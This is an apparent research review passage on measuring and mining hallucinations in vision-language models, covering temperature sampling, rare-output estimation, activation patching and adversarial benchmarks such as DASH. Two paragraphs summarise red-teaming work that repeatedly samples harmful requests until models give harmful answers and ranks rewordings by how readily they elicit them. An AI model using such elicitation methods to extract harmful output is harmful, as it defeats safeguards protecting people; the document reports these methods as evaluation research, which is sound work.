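
Few studies have directly measured how temperature affects hallucination in vision-language models. In *Generate, but Verify*, Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) varied the temperature for captions from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an older model. With the existing methods they tested, higher temperatures led to captions that contained more hallucinations and mentioned fewer of the objects actually in the image. Because the captions got worse overall, it is harder to treat the extra hallucinations as the same kind of failure the model ordinarily makes.

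Their own system, REVERSE, removes hallucinations by resampling at higher temperatures. They train the model to flag phrases it is unsure about. When the probability of a flag passes a threshold, the system goes back and resamples the phrase at a gradually rising temperature. Adding this step lowered the CHAIR score on the AMBER benchmark from 7.2 to 6.0 percent. This is the effect in the last row of the first table, where a higher temperature gives the model a chance to avoid a word it would normally choose. The share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 53.2 to 51.0 percent, so part of the improvement may come from the model writing less.

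Temperature also seems to affect what hallucinations look like in a model's internals. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) tested LLaVA-v1.5-7B at five temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, and the accuracy of its hallucination detectors changed with the temperature. A test on text models is more informative. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) collected Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions at several temperatures and trained classifiers to recognize hallucinated answers from the model's attention patterns. The classifiers did better at higher temperatures, but not because they had more hallucinations to learn from, since every training set contained 1,000 hallucinated and 1,000 correct answers. One explanation in the paper is that hallucinations at high temperatures have different characteristics.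 The classifiers may also be detecting unusual wording, which would be just as much of a problem in a causal study.

Chen, Yang and colleagues repeated their caption experiments at $T = 1$ with three random seeds and found the same trends as with greedy decoding, both in how well each detector performed and in which detectors relied on a word's position in the caption. This suggests that sampling itself is less of a problem than raising the temperature, though it doesn't establish that hallucinations have the same causes under both decoding methods.

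### Estimating failures that are too rare to observe

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) explains why very rare outputs are hard to measure by random sampling. If a behaviour has a probability well below $1/n$, then $n$ random samples will almost always contain no case of it, so we can't use them to distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

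Wu and Hilton used small language models of one, two and four layers that always output their top-scoring token, so the randomness came from the inputs. They chose target tokens that the models output for between one in a billion and one in 100,000 random inputs, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model. One pair of methods searched for inputs that favour the target token and corrected for this with importance weights. The other pair extrapolated from the model's scores on random inputs. Both pairs outperformed plain sampling, and the first tended to do better than the second.

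The first approach resembles the image searches described earlier. The second applies more directly to ordinary images, because its simplest version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest one. For a yes/no question, this gap corresponds to the logit margin. If the margins on a set of absent-object questions averaged 6 with a standard deviation of 2, a negative margin would be more than three standard deviations below the mean, and the model would hallucinate on about 0.13 percent of questions, or 2 in 1,500. A researcher could make this estimate without seeing any failures, but it assumes that the curve still fits at the extreme end, and it doesn't provide any images to study.

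Jones and colleagues instead forecast how bad the worst cases will be. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled output shows the behaviour, and find that the largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. They take the ten highest probabilities in a small test, convert each probability $p$ into a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of the number of queries.

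Some of their tests used questions similar to yes/no questions, with two possible actions, one of them undesirable. They varied the instructions given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used at most 1,000 sets of instructions to forecast the highest probability of the undesirable choice among up to 90,000 sets. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method.

Applied to hallucination, the elicitation probability is $P(\text{yes})$ at $T = 1$, and greedy decoding fails once it exceeds one half. Suppose the smallest margin is typically 4 among 100 ordinary questions and 2 among 1,000. Extending the line through these two points puts the highest $P(\text{yes})$ at about 32 percent for 10,000 questions and 55 percent for 100,000, so the first greedy failure should appear at around 60,000 questions. The forecast could help decide how many photographs to collect. It assumes that the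 new photographs come from the same source as the tested ones, and a few unusual images can distort it because it relies on only ten values.

### Whether the extra failures are noise

One objection to sampling at a higher temperature is that the resulting answers are noise. At a high enough temperature, any model can produce any answer, so a "yes" sampled by chance doesn't show a tendency to hallucinate.

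Failures from single draws at a high temperature are largely due to chance. RePOPE confirmed about 1,476 absent-object questions in the random split. If a model favored the correct answer by a logit margin of 8 on every one, a single draw per question would give about 0.5 failures at $T = 1$ and about 27 at $T = 2$, and chance alone would determine which questions failed. InternVL2.5-78B produced only 12 apparent failures on this split. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for text models. Higher temperatures generally gave answers with more varied meanings, but this didn't consistently make hallucinations easier to detect, and some of the added variation had nothing to do with hallucination.

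The objection is much weaker for repeated sampling at the usual temperature, because the failure rate is then a stable property of each item. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five language models, first with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times each at $T = 1$. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests with greedy decoding, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent with repeated sampling. For Phi-4 the figures were 1.0 and 27.1 percent.

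The failures were also spread very unevenly. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each request and for 25 rewordings of it, and the estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. They then sampled from the rewordings with the highest estimates, and harmful answers appeared after fewer draws. This confirmed the ranking, which would not exist if the failures were noise. The requests were for harmful text, so the result supports the method but does not show how unevenly hallucinations are spread across images.

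For yes/no questions, the margin from a single run gives the same ranking as repeated sampling at any temperature, because a smaller margin always means a higher chance of "yes". Captions require repeated sampling. If the model mentions an absent object in 3 percent of its captions for an image at $T = 1$, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of 100 captions will mention it. Counting how many of the 100 mention the object then separates images with a persistent error from those with a single unlucky draw.

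## Studying contrasts instead of failures

Correcting labels, searching and sampling all collect wrong answers, while the fourth approach is meant to work without them. Activation patching needs two runs that differ in a known way, but neither run has to give a wrong answer. For example, the correct answer to "Is there a dog in the image?" is yes for a photograph with a dog and no for a similar one without a dog, and a good model gets both right.

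Higher accuracy makes data easier to collect when a study needs pairs of images that the model answers correctly. If a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly and its errors on the two images are independent, it gets both right in 81 percent of pairs. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses such pairs for questions about left and right. It mirrors each image, which reverses the correct answer, and keeps only the pairs where the model answers both versions correctly. Model errors would confound this comparison, so the method discards the cases that the other approaches try to collect.

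The contrast can also come from the prompt. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) runs a model twice on an altered image, such as a blue strawberry, once with a prompt that calls for the colour in the picture and once with a prompt that calls for the usual colour. Patching in both directions between the runs identifies components that affect whether the model answers "blue" or "red". "Red" is the correct answer to the second prompt, so it doesn't count as a failure.

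### Pairs of images

*Where Hallucinations Live* (Hegde, Liu et al., 2026) used 500 paired records to study models with discrete image tokens. These models replace the numbers for each part of an image with the closest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. In 300 of the records, taken from the NaturalBench benchmark, swapping the image changes the correct answer. The other 200 are POPE items with noise added to the visual tokens.

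Hegde and colleagues looked for a circuit in the attention part of the first layer, using three criteria. The clean and corrupted runs had to diverge early in the network and still differ in later layers. Enough attention had to flow from the image tokens to the end of the prompt. The noise also had to move most image tokens closer to the wrong codebook entry. Ten of 25 models met all three criteria, including five that the researchers had built for the purpose.

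None of these criteria depends on whether the model answers correctly. Lumina-mGPT met all three, although it answered "yes" to only 0.07 percent of POPE's questions, so an analysis based on failures would have had almost no examples to study. But the result also means a model can have the circuit without hallucinating on the test.

To find out whether the circuit causes hallucinations, Hegde and colleagues switched off the first layer's attention. VILA-U gave the clearest results:

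| VILA-U | Before | After | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers, POPE | 81.0% | 72.6% | −8.4 (−9.7 to −7.2) |
| Accuracy, POPE | 61.9% | 66.1% | +4.2 (2.9 to 5.5) |
| Accuracy, AMBER | 39.7% | 56.6% | +16.9 (16.3 to 17.6) |
| Hallucinated share of objects in captions | 10.3% | 7.1% | −3.2 (−5.4 to −0.8) |
| Captions with a hallucinated object | 35.8% | 17.6% | −18.2 (−22.8 to −13.8) |
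| Real objects mentioned in captions | 58.5% | 51.6% | −6.9 (−9.0 to −4.9) |

The intervals come from resampling the benchmark questions and caption images, so they apply to the effect of switching off the layer, not to the patching.

This is good evidence that a contrast can lead to a component that contributes to real hallucinations. The captions became much shorter, but cutting the original captions to the same length lowered the hallucinated share only to 9.5 percent, so length explains less than a third of the improvement. Total hallucinations fell from 310 to 192, although hallucinated dining tables rose from 20 to 43 and sports balls from 8 to 25.

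However, VILA-U is a weak model. Its accuracy and share of "yes" answers imply that it wrongly answered "yes" to about 69 percent of questions about absent objects before the change and 56 percent after it. Liquid and Anole also have the circuit, but switching off the layer left them mostly unable to respond. Liquid's "yes" answers fell from 78.2 percent to zero, and its captions came out empty.

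Hegde and colleagues also report that the benefit was concentrated in the images with the most hallucinations. Captions for the 76 images with at least two hallucinated objects lost 1.59 of them on average, while captions for the other 424 barely changed. They take this as a sign that the circuit acts where hallucination occurs. But a caption with no hallucinated objects can't end up with fewer, and captions chosen for their high counts would tend to improve after almost any change that rewrites them. Repeating the caption test with a different layer switched off would show how much of the pattern is specific to this circuit.

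### Editing one part of the image

*V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) changes only the relevant part of an image, whereas two separate photographs usually differ in more than the object being studied, and noise affects the whole image. The researchers start with yes/no questions from GQA, a large collection of questions about photographs. GPT-4o rewrites each question to change an object, an attribute or a relation, for example by replacing "chair" with "table". One program then outlines the matching region of the image, and another repaints it. The researchers checked the edits by hand and discarded about 10 percent.

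They kept an example only if the model answered correctly for the original image and changed its answer after the edit. The changed answer is normally correct for the edited image, so these pairs don't require failures either. The edits also left the rest of the image largely intact. For questions about indoor objects, the original and edited images had an average CLIP similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.60 for the strongest noise tested.

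The second half of the method does need failures. It tests attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer, by replacing one head's output with the average output of the others in its layer. "Positive" heads are those whose replacement most reduces the probability of the correct answer on questions the model got right. "Negative" heads are those whose replacement most increases that probability on questions the model got wrong. LLaVA-1.5-7B made about 550 errors (calculated) on the 4,902 object questions, including missed objects as well as hallucinations. A stronger model would make fewer errors, leaving less data for identifying negative heads.

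Wang and colleagues then amplified the positive heads and weakened the negative ones. They transferred the heads and settings found on GQA to POPE without adjusting them, and accuracy rose in every split for both models tested. However, the hallucination rate, which can be calculated from the published accuracy and recall, mostly rose as well:

| Model and split | Accuracy | Present objects found | False "yes" rate |
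|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, popular | 85.8% → 86.6% | 76.7% → 79.8% | 5.1% → 6.6% |
| LLaVA, adversarial | 83.5% → 84.3% | 76.7% → 79.5% | 9.7% → 10.9% |
| InstructBLIP, popular | 84.2% → 85.7% | 73.1% → 79.5% | 4.7% → 8.1% |
| InstructBLIP, adversarial | 83.0% → 84.8% | 73.1% → 78.3% | 7.1% → 8.7% |

In the random split, LLaVA's rate stayed at about 3 percent and InstructBLIP's rose. The gain in accuracy therefore came mainly from finding more of the objects present. The transfer is evidence that the heads matter for answering questions about objects, but changing them did not reduce hallucination overall.

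### The logit margin as a graded outcome

A researcher can also keep POPE's ordinary absent-object questions and use the logit margin instead of dividing the answers into right and wrong, so that near misses (a "no" with a small margin) count too. For each component $c$, the researcher can fit a line that relates its indirect effect on question $i$ to the margin $m_i$ in the clean run:

$$\text{IE}_i(c) = \alpha_c + \beta_c m_i + \varepsilon_i$$

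Here $\alpha_c$ is the effect the line predicts at a margin of zero, $\beta_c$ is the change in effect for each additional point of margin, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the line doesn't explain. Five invented questions illustrate this:

| Margin | Indirect effect | Effect as a share of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 18% |
| 7 | 1.1 | 16% |
| 9 | 1.5 | 17% |

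The model answers all five correctly, so there are no failures to compare with the correct answers. The line can still be fitted, with $\alpha_c = 0.04$ and $\beta_c = 0.16$. Extrapolated to a hallucination with a margin of −2, it predicts an effect of −0.28.

A positive slope doesn't prove that the component causes hallucination. Patching pulls the margin towards its clean value, so a component that carries visual information will usually have a larger effect when the clean margin is larger. If the corrupted margin in the example is always zero, this component restores roughly the same share of the margin every time, so it doesn't explain why some margins are small. A component whose share changes for the near misses would be more informative. A component with no slope might be too, because one that lowers every margin by 0.8 can turn a narrow "no" into a "yes" while leaving confident answers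 unchanged.

The main advantage is greater statistical power, because the analysis uses every question. Suppose a model fails on 12 of 1,500 questions and its margins follow a bell curve. The average failure then has a margin about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean. If the effect changes linearly with the margin, a difference in effect of 0.3 standard deviations between failures and correct answers corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11 between effect and margin. With all 1,500 questions, that correlation is 4.2 standard errors from zero. Comparing the 12 failures with the rest gives a difference only 1.0 standard error from zero. These figures are calculated from the assumptions above.

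Label errors still matter even when all the answers are "no". If annotators overlooked an object that the model correctly recognizes, the model will have a very low margin on that question, and points at the ends of a fitted line have the most influence on its slope. The labels of the lowest-margin questions therefore need checking.

Liu and colleagues could fit this regression to their existing patching results without running the models again.

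### Weaker models and earlier checkpoints

If a model rarely fails, researchers can also study failures in a weaker model, or in an earlier checkpoint (a version saved partway through training), and assume the stronger model fails for the same reasons. Evidence on weaker models suggests that broad patterns may carry over but specific components often do not.

Liu and colleagues compared circuits across models and found grounding and hallucination components at broadly similar depths. But the layer-by-layer patterns had correlations of at most 0.33 in absolute value between models, and InternVL3-8B was no more similar to InternVL3-14B than to models from other families. A list of components from the 8B model would therefore be a poor guide to those in the 14B model.

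An intervention can also fail to transfer between models. Switching off the first layer's attention raised VILA-U's POPE accuracy by 4.2 points, but Hegde and colleagues found that it lowered LLaVA-1.6's by 0.7 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by 34.3. These models differ in architecture as well as strength, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a weaker model.

The comparison is cleaner within one model family. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on pictures such as a blue banana, where the visible colour conflicts with the usual one. Qwen2-VL-7B favoured the usual colour for 137 of 493 images and the 72B version for 39, so the smaller model did supply more failures. The researchers then copied internal values from a run on a normally coloured picture and counted how often the answer changed to the usual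 colour. In the 7B model, copying only the image tokens produced 70 percent as many changes as copying all the tokens, while in the 72B model it produced just as many. The smaller model evidently carries some of the relevant information in other tokens.

None of these studies follows a model through saved checkpoints, so they offer no direct evidence for using an earlier one. The closest case is Anole, a version of Chameleon trained further to generate images. The extra training raised its share of "yes" answers on POPE from 22.3 to 75.3 percent and increased the attention measure in Hegde and colleagues' test fivefold. Because training can change how often a model answers "yes" and the circuit under study, there is reason to check an earlier checkpoint's failures against the final model's.

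### Whether a contrast can explain a failure

The main objection to all these designs is that they show how a model uses visual evidence when it succeeds. This explains its failures only if they occur when the same process is weak. A separate mechanism might cause hallucinations instead, and pairs of correct answers could miss it.

Near misses could differ from failures even if a hallucination is just a margin below zero and nothing special has to happen at that point, because the same margin can arise in different ways. Visual evidence worth 5 points against a learned expectation worth 4 gives a margin of 1, and so does evidence worth 2 against an expectation worth 1. Near misses could mostly be of one kind and failures of the other.

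The blue-banana results count against the simplest version of the reply, that failures occur when the visual evidence is weak. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that the model's internal values differed about as much between the blue and yellow pictures when it gave the wrong colour as when it gave the right one. A simple classifier could also read the colour from those values about equally well in both cases. They conclude that the models encode the colour but don't use it when answering. The results are still compatible with a graded competition between the image and the expectation. It is also unclear how far they apply to object hallucination, since an absent object has no colour or shape to encode.

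The sign reversal in the dual-pathway study may not be stronger evidence of a separate mechanism, because a single graded process could also produce it. The line in the five-question example, for instance, predicts positive effects on correct answers and a negative effect on a failure.

A better test is whether failures depart from the line. This requires one more term, in which $h_i$ is 1 for a genuine failure and 0 for a correct answer:

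$$\text{IE}_i(c) = \alpha_c + \beta_c m_i + \gamma_c h_i + \varepsilon_i$$

If genuine failures come from the same process as near misses and differ only in degree, $\gamma_c$ should be close to zero for the components that matter. If the line fits the near misses well, a clear jump in several of these components that repeats on new questions would refute this view. It would also be refuted if suppressing components chosen from near misses raised the margins of new near misses but not those of genuine failures.

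Both tests need genuine failures, but fewer than a search through every component would. With 50 independent failures among 1,500 questions, the standard error of the jump works out to about 0.16 standard deviations, so a jump of half a standard deviation in a component chosen beforehand would be about three standard errors from zero. InternVL2.5-78B's adversarial answers contain 52 to 64 genuine failures even without the reversed labels, which is roughly enough.

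## Whether mined failures occur on the same kinds of images as ordinary ones

It is easier to check whether mined and ordinary failures occur on the same kinds of images than whether they have the same internal causes, because the first check needs only the images, questions and answers, and no patching.

Mined failures are representative of ordinary ones if they have the same mix of objects, scenes and confusions. A confusion here is whatever seems to have caused the model's error, such as a lookalike, something that usually appears with the missing object, or a link between words. A link between words seems to be why PaliGemma reports a leopard in pictures of beads.

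A method can find very few failures and still be representative. Let $p_k$ be the share of ordinary failures that are of kind $k$, and $s_k$ the chance that the method picks up a failure of that kind. The share of kind $k$ among the mined failures is then

$$q_k = \frac{p_k\, s_k}{\sum_j p_j\, s_j}$$

The mix stays the same if the search finds an equal share $s_k$ of every kind of failure, even if that share is small. But suppose lookalikes cause 50 percent of ordinary failures, usual companions 40 percent and word links 10 percent. If the search finds 2, 10 and 20 percent of these, respectively, the mined failures will be 14 percent lookalikes, 57 percent companions and 29 percent word links.

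The comparison also needs to draw mined and ordinary failures from the same image source, because web pictures and COCO photographs differ even before any mining. Neither source quite matches what users upload.

### What each method leaves out

Each way of collecting failures amounts to a selection rule:

| Rule | What it favours | What becomes rarer or disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Take POPE's errors and correct the labels | COCO's 80 categories | Failures on rare objects, ambiguous items |
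| Choose the absent object by CLIP similarity | Objects that CLIP matches to the image | Confusions that CLIP doesn't share |
| Retrieve similar images with CLIP | Groups of images that CLIP places together | One-off failures |
| Reject images if a strict detector reacts | Images with no trace of the object | Lookalikes that mislead both detector and model |
| Require several models to fail | Failures the models share | Failures specific to the model under study |
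| Raise the temperature | Questions the model normally gets right | Failures under greedy decoding, as a share of the total |

Xie and colleagues use CLIP as a stand-in for the models they test, arguing that it should make similar predictions because it also learned from large numbers of image-text pairs. If they are right, the rule should be good at finding errors that start in the image encoder, which in many models is a version of CLIP. It is less likely to find errors that come from the language model, which CLIP lacks.

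DASH, the web search described earlier, discards one-off failures in its final stage because it keeps only images that resemble another image that misled the model. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that some failures may have too few similar images in the collection to count as systematic. They also say that the strict detector threshold could be a limitation for the most advanced models. This seems likely, because if a strong model makes few careless errors, more of its remaining hallucinations will probably involve things that resemble the object.

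There is some direct evidence that DASH finds kinds of failure that ordinary collections don't contain. For several examples, including the wellington boots in which PaliGemma hallucinated an apple, Augustin and colleagues looked up the most similar images in COCO's training set (about 80,000 images) and Objects365 (1.7 million). PaliGemma answered correctly on all of these similar images. For instance, it hallucinates a sausage in pictures of baobabs, but not in the pictures of other trees in Objects365. These are individual examples, so they don't show what fraction of DASH's failures are missing from ordinary collections.

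### Whether other models fail on the same images

A failure that occurs in many models is less likely to be a quirk of one search. Augustin and colleagues tested other models on the images that DASH had found for its three source models, and tested each source model on the images found for the other two. The last column of the table gives the share of "yes" answers on a separate set of images that do contain the named object.

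| Model | Hallucinated on DASH's images, average | "Yes" when the object is present |
|---|---|---|
| Prismatic with CLIP encoder | 60% | 83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 56% | 87% |
| Prismatic with SigLIP encoder | 43% | 77% |
| PaliGemma | 35% | 81% |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 31% | 83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT Llama | 31% | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19% | 85% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 18% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2-VL-11B | 11% | 80% |

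The failures are clearly shared to some extent. In the study of leading questions described earlier, Qwen2-VL-7B wrongly answered "yes" to 2.1 percent of plain questions about random absent objects, compared with 19 percent here. The 72B version, which has a much larger language model, did about as badly as the 7B version.

The two Prismatic models have the same language model but different image encoders. The one with CLIP hallucinated on 60 percent of the images and the one with SigLIP, a similar encoder, on 43 percent. The CLIP version also answers "yes" more often when the object is present. On a log-odds scale, that difference works out to a little over half the difference in hallucinations, so a general tendency to answer "yes" probably explains only part of the difference in hallucinations.

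Some of the rest could come from DASH's use of CLIP to retrieve images. The images that misled PaliGemma also misled the CLIP version of Prismatic more often than the SigLIP version (60 against 44 percent for DASH-LLM and 49 against 34 percent for DASH-OPT), even though PaliGemma itself uses SigLIP. This could be because the search favours images that are hard for CLIP, or because the CLIP version is the weaker model.

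DASH found the fewest images for LLaVA-NeXT Mistral, but those images misled the other models most often. Qwen2-VL-7B hallucinated on 24 to 25 percent of them, compared with 15 to 18 percent of those found for PaliGemma or LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna. Searching for failures in a more resistant model seems to find errors that more models share.

For a causal study, however, using another model's failures is inefficient. Qwen2-VL-7B's 19 percent is no higher than the 22.8 percent calculated earlier for questions that Xie and colleagues chose by image match on ordinary Objects365 photographs. The two tests use different objects, and nobody checked the labels behind the second figure, but someone studying Qwen2-VL would do better to search for failures on Qwen2-VL itself.

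### How the selection of DASH-B affects its results

The DASH-B benchmark consists of failures that transferred to other models. Augustin and colleagues pooled the images from all three source models and kept those on which both Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL-11B also hallucinated, to exclude errors specific to the source models. They then chose 70 objects and, for each one, kept between 3 and 50 images that two people agreed did not contain it.

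Llama 3.2-VL hallucinated on about 11 percent of DASH's images, so this rule alone excludes at least 89 percent of them. It also excludes failures that only one of the two selecting models makes, and Augustin and colleagues show several of these. The remaining errors are widely shared, which suits a benchmark, but a researcher studying one model also needs the errors that only that model makes.

On average, PaliGemma2-3B, Ovis2-8B and LLaVA-OneVision correctly answered "no" on 48.6 percent of these images, compared with 96.0 percent on POPE. This average leaves out GPT-4o-mini, which did considerably better on DASH-B. The two selecting models would score zero because every image had to mislead both. (Augustin and colleagues write that they would score 100 percent "by design", which looks like a slip.)

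The gap shows that DASH-B is harder, but not whether it contains the same kinds of failure in a more concentrated form. If it did, the models that hallucinate least on POPE should also tend to hallucinate least on DASH-B. The published results allow a rough check (the POPE rates are calculated from the counts given earlier):

| Model | Hallucination rate, POPE | Hallucination rate, DASH-B |
|---|---|---|
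| PaliGemma2-3B | 2.7% | 59.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 4.2% | 39.8% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 4.3% | 49.7% |
| Ovis2-8B | 5.1% | 55.2% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 14.4% | 42.7% |

PaliGemma2-3B has the lowest hallucination rate on POPE and the highest on DASH-B. InternVL2.5-26B has by far the highest rate on POPE and the second lowest on DASH-B. A general tendency to say "yes" can't explain this, because it would raise a model's rate on both tests. This suggests that the two tests contain different kinds of failure. But the comparison covers only five models, the POPE rates use uncorrected labels, and the tests word their questions differently.

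A training experiment, however, suggests some overlap between mined and ordinary failures. Augustin and colleagues trained PaliGemma to answer "no" on 200 of DASH's images per object, and also trained it on 400 images that did contain the object. None of the training images came from DASH-B. Correct rejections on DASH-B rose from 26.4 to 45.9 percent, and accuracy on AMBER's existence questions rose from 93.2 to 95.4 percent. PaliGemma also recognized more of the objects that were present (85.1 percent, up from 81.1), so it hadn't simply learned to say "no" more often.

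This is mild evidence that mined failures overlap with those on an unrelated test. Accuracy on POPE fell slightly, from 87.2 to 86.4 percent, but POPE could hardly have shown a benefit, because PaliGemma's 137 apparent failures are only 1.5 percent of its 9,000 questions and about half weren't genuine.

### The older dispute over adversarial test sets

Researchers working on text-only language models had a similar argument several years earlier. Their standard tests were becoming too easy, so some built new ones from examples that a chosen model, the adversary, got wrong. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), annotators wrote examples meant to mislead the adversary but not another person. The aim was a test that would also challenge future models.

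Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A benchmark built this way leaves out skills the model has already mastered, even if the task needs them, and concentrates on a few weaknesses at the expense of variety. It also favors models that differ from the one used to collect the failures, since a new model can score well by making other errors that the benchmark doesn't test for.

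A later paper, *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021), adds that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as measures of ability. If a model makes any errors, someone can build a test on which it scores zero, and similar models will also do badly. Likewise, a score of 49 percent on DASH-B doesn't mean that a model hallucinates half the time, or even often.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested these concerns with 18 adversary models and four datasets. Its filtering algorithm trains many simple classifiers on an adversary's internal representations, removes the examples that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats. On one dataset, most models scored 80 to 90 percent before filtering, and none scored above 45 percent after filtering with the strongest adversary.

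Almost every model also dropped several places in the ranking when its own base model had served as the adversary for filtering, and none rose. Filtering with stronger adversaries left more examples on which the original annotators had disagreed. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these examples were mislabelled, ambiguous or just difficult.

*Dynabench* (2021), which proposes a platform for collecting such examples, acknowledges that their distribution may be unnatural. It suggests using an ensemble of different models as the adversary and adding naturally collected examples so that the test covers average cases as well as the worst ones. It also notes that results on *Adversarial NLI* didn't differ dramatically between models, so dependence on the adversary was perhaps not yet a big problem. Phang and colleagues found that RoBERTa-Large, the adversary in that dataset's second and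 third rounds, scored markedly below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored near chance. But they had only two adversaries to examine in that dataset and drew no firm conclusion.

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) reports a more favourable result for training, a related use. Ordinary examples were more useful at first, but after many rounds, models trained on adversarial examples did better on a test written by experts. The advantage was greatest when the researchers updated the adversary after each round. Presumably each update removes some weaknesses, so the annotators have to find new ones.

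A causal study can't use this approach, because the model under study has to stay the same. An ensemble wouldn't help much either, since failures shared by several models leave out those specific to the one being studied. Narrow coverage and ambiguous items are concerns for such a study, but unfairness between models isn't. Adding ordinary failures would help broaden coverage. Phang and colleagues say an ensemble wouldn't reduce the share of low-agreement examples, so human checks would still be necessary.

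### What remains valid when cases are selected by outcome

Unrepresentative failures can still be useful for some comparisons. Medical researchers have the same problem with rare diseases and often use case-control sampling. They choose people with the disease (cases) and people without it (controls), then compare how many in each group were exposed to a suspected cause. Here the cases are genuine failures, the controls are correct "no" answers, and the exposure is some feature of the image, such as a misleading cue.

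This sampling can't show how common failures are, because the researcher decides how many cases and controls to include. It can preserve the odds ratio, which compares the odds of failure with and without the cue:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{\text{failures with cue} \,/\, \text{correct answers with cue}}{\text{failures without cue} \,/\, \text{correct answers without cue}}$$

Suppose a model answers 10,000 absent-object questions. It fails on 4 percent of the 2,000 questions whose image contains the cue and on 1 percent of the other 8,000. A researcher uses one in 40 of the correct answers as controls and finds some of the failures by searching.

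| Sample | Failures, cue | Failures, no cue | Correct, cue | Correct, no cue | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 questions | 80 | 80 | 1,920 | 7,920 | 4.1 |
| Search finds half of each kind | 40 | 40 | 48 | 198 | 4.1 |
| Search finds 75% with cue, 25% without | 60 | 20 | 48 | 198 | 12.4 |

In the second row, the failure rates appear to be 45 and 17 percent instead of 4 and 1 percent, but the odds ratio is still correct. In the third row, the search finds failures with the cue three times as easily as failures without it, so the odds ratio is three times too high. Case-control sampling works only if the selection of failures is unrelated to the feature under study.

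The controls have to meet the same condition. If $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the chances of including a failure with and without the cue, and $c_1$ and $c_0$ are the same chances for correct answers, then

$$\text{OR}_{\text{sample}} = \text{OR} \times \frac{s_1/s_0}{c_1/c_0}$$

This suggests that, for a search like DASH, better controls would be the images it retrieves and then discards because the model correctly answers "no". They come from the same queries and pass the same detector as the failures, so most of the selection affects both groups equally and cancels out. If the failures came from the web and the controls from COCO, cartoons would appear to cause hallucination simply because COCO has few of them.

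It doesn't cancel for lookalikes, because those that mislead the model are more likely to mislead the detector too, while images with other lookalikes tend to be kept as controls. The search therefore loses more failures than controls among images with lookalikes, which makes lookalikes seem less important than they are. Sampling at a higher temperature also violates the condition if the feature affects the logit margin, because a higher temperature shrinks the difference in failure rates between questions with small and large margins.

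### Estimating what two searches both miss

The overlap between two searches gives some idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and then count the marked ones in a second catch.

Suppose one search finds 40 clusters of failures and another finds 50, with 10 in common. The second search found 10 of the first search's 40 clusters, or a quarter. If it is equally likely to find any cluster, its 50 clusters should be about a quarter of the total, which makes 200. In general, the estimate is

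$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of clusters found and $m$ is the number in common. The two searches have found 80 different clusters between them, so about 120 remain. With only 5 in common, the estimate would be 400.

The estimate assumes that all clusters are equally easy to find. If some are easier for both searches, the searches will tend to find the same ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. For example, if each search has a 30 percent chance of finding each of 100 easy clusters and a 5 percent chance of finding each of 300 hard ones, each will find about 45 clusters, with about 10 in common. The estimate would then be around 208, roughly half the true total of 400. The estimate also leaves out clusters that neither search can find, such as those the detector always rejects. If the searches specialize in different kinds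 of failure, they overlap less, and the estimate can be too high.

DASH's results for "dam" show that the estimate can be misleading. The simpler version found 4 clusters, all natural waterfalls and water surfaces, and the version with optimized pictures found 10, which also covered these scenes. If all 4 clusters count as shared, the estimate is 4 × 10 / 4 = 10, which would mean that the second version had found every cluster. But both versions start from the same 50 descriptions and use the same image collection and detector, so we should expect a large overlap even if both miss many clusters.

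A more useful second list would be a sample of ordinary failures. If 15 of 60 ordinary failures belong to kinds that the search found, those kinds account for about 25 percent of ordinary failures, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 16 to 37 percent. This estimate doesn't assume that all kinds are equally easy to find, because nobody searched for the ordinary failures.

Augustin and colleagues already have nearly everything this comparison needs for PaliGemma. They have 71 genuine failures from POPE and 5,787 clusters from the two versions of DASH, which cover all 80 COCO categories. POPE's popular and adversarial questions both favour certain objects, so using only the random split would give a fairer but much smaller sample. Someone would still have to judge which failures match which clusters, and run both sets with the same question wording to avoid mistaking differences between the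 questions for differences between the images.

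## Whether mined failures have the same internal causes as ordinary ones

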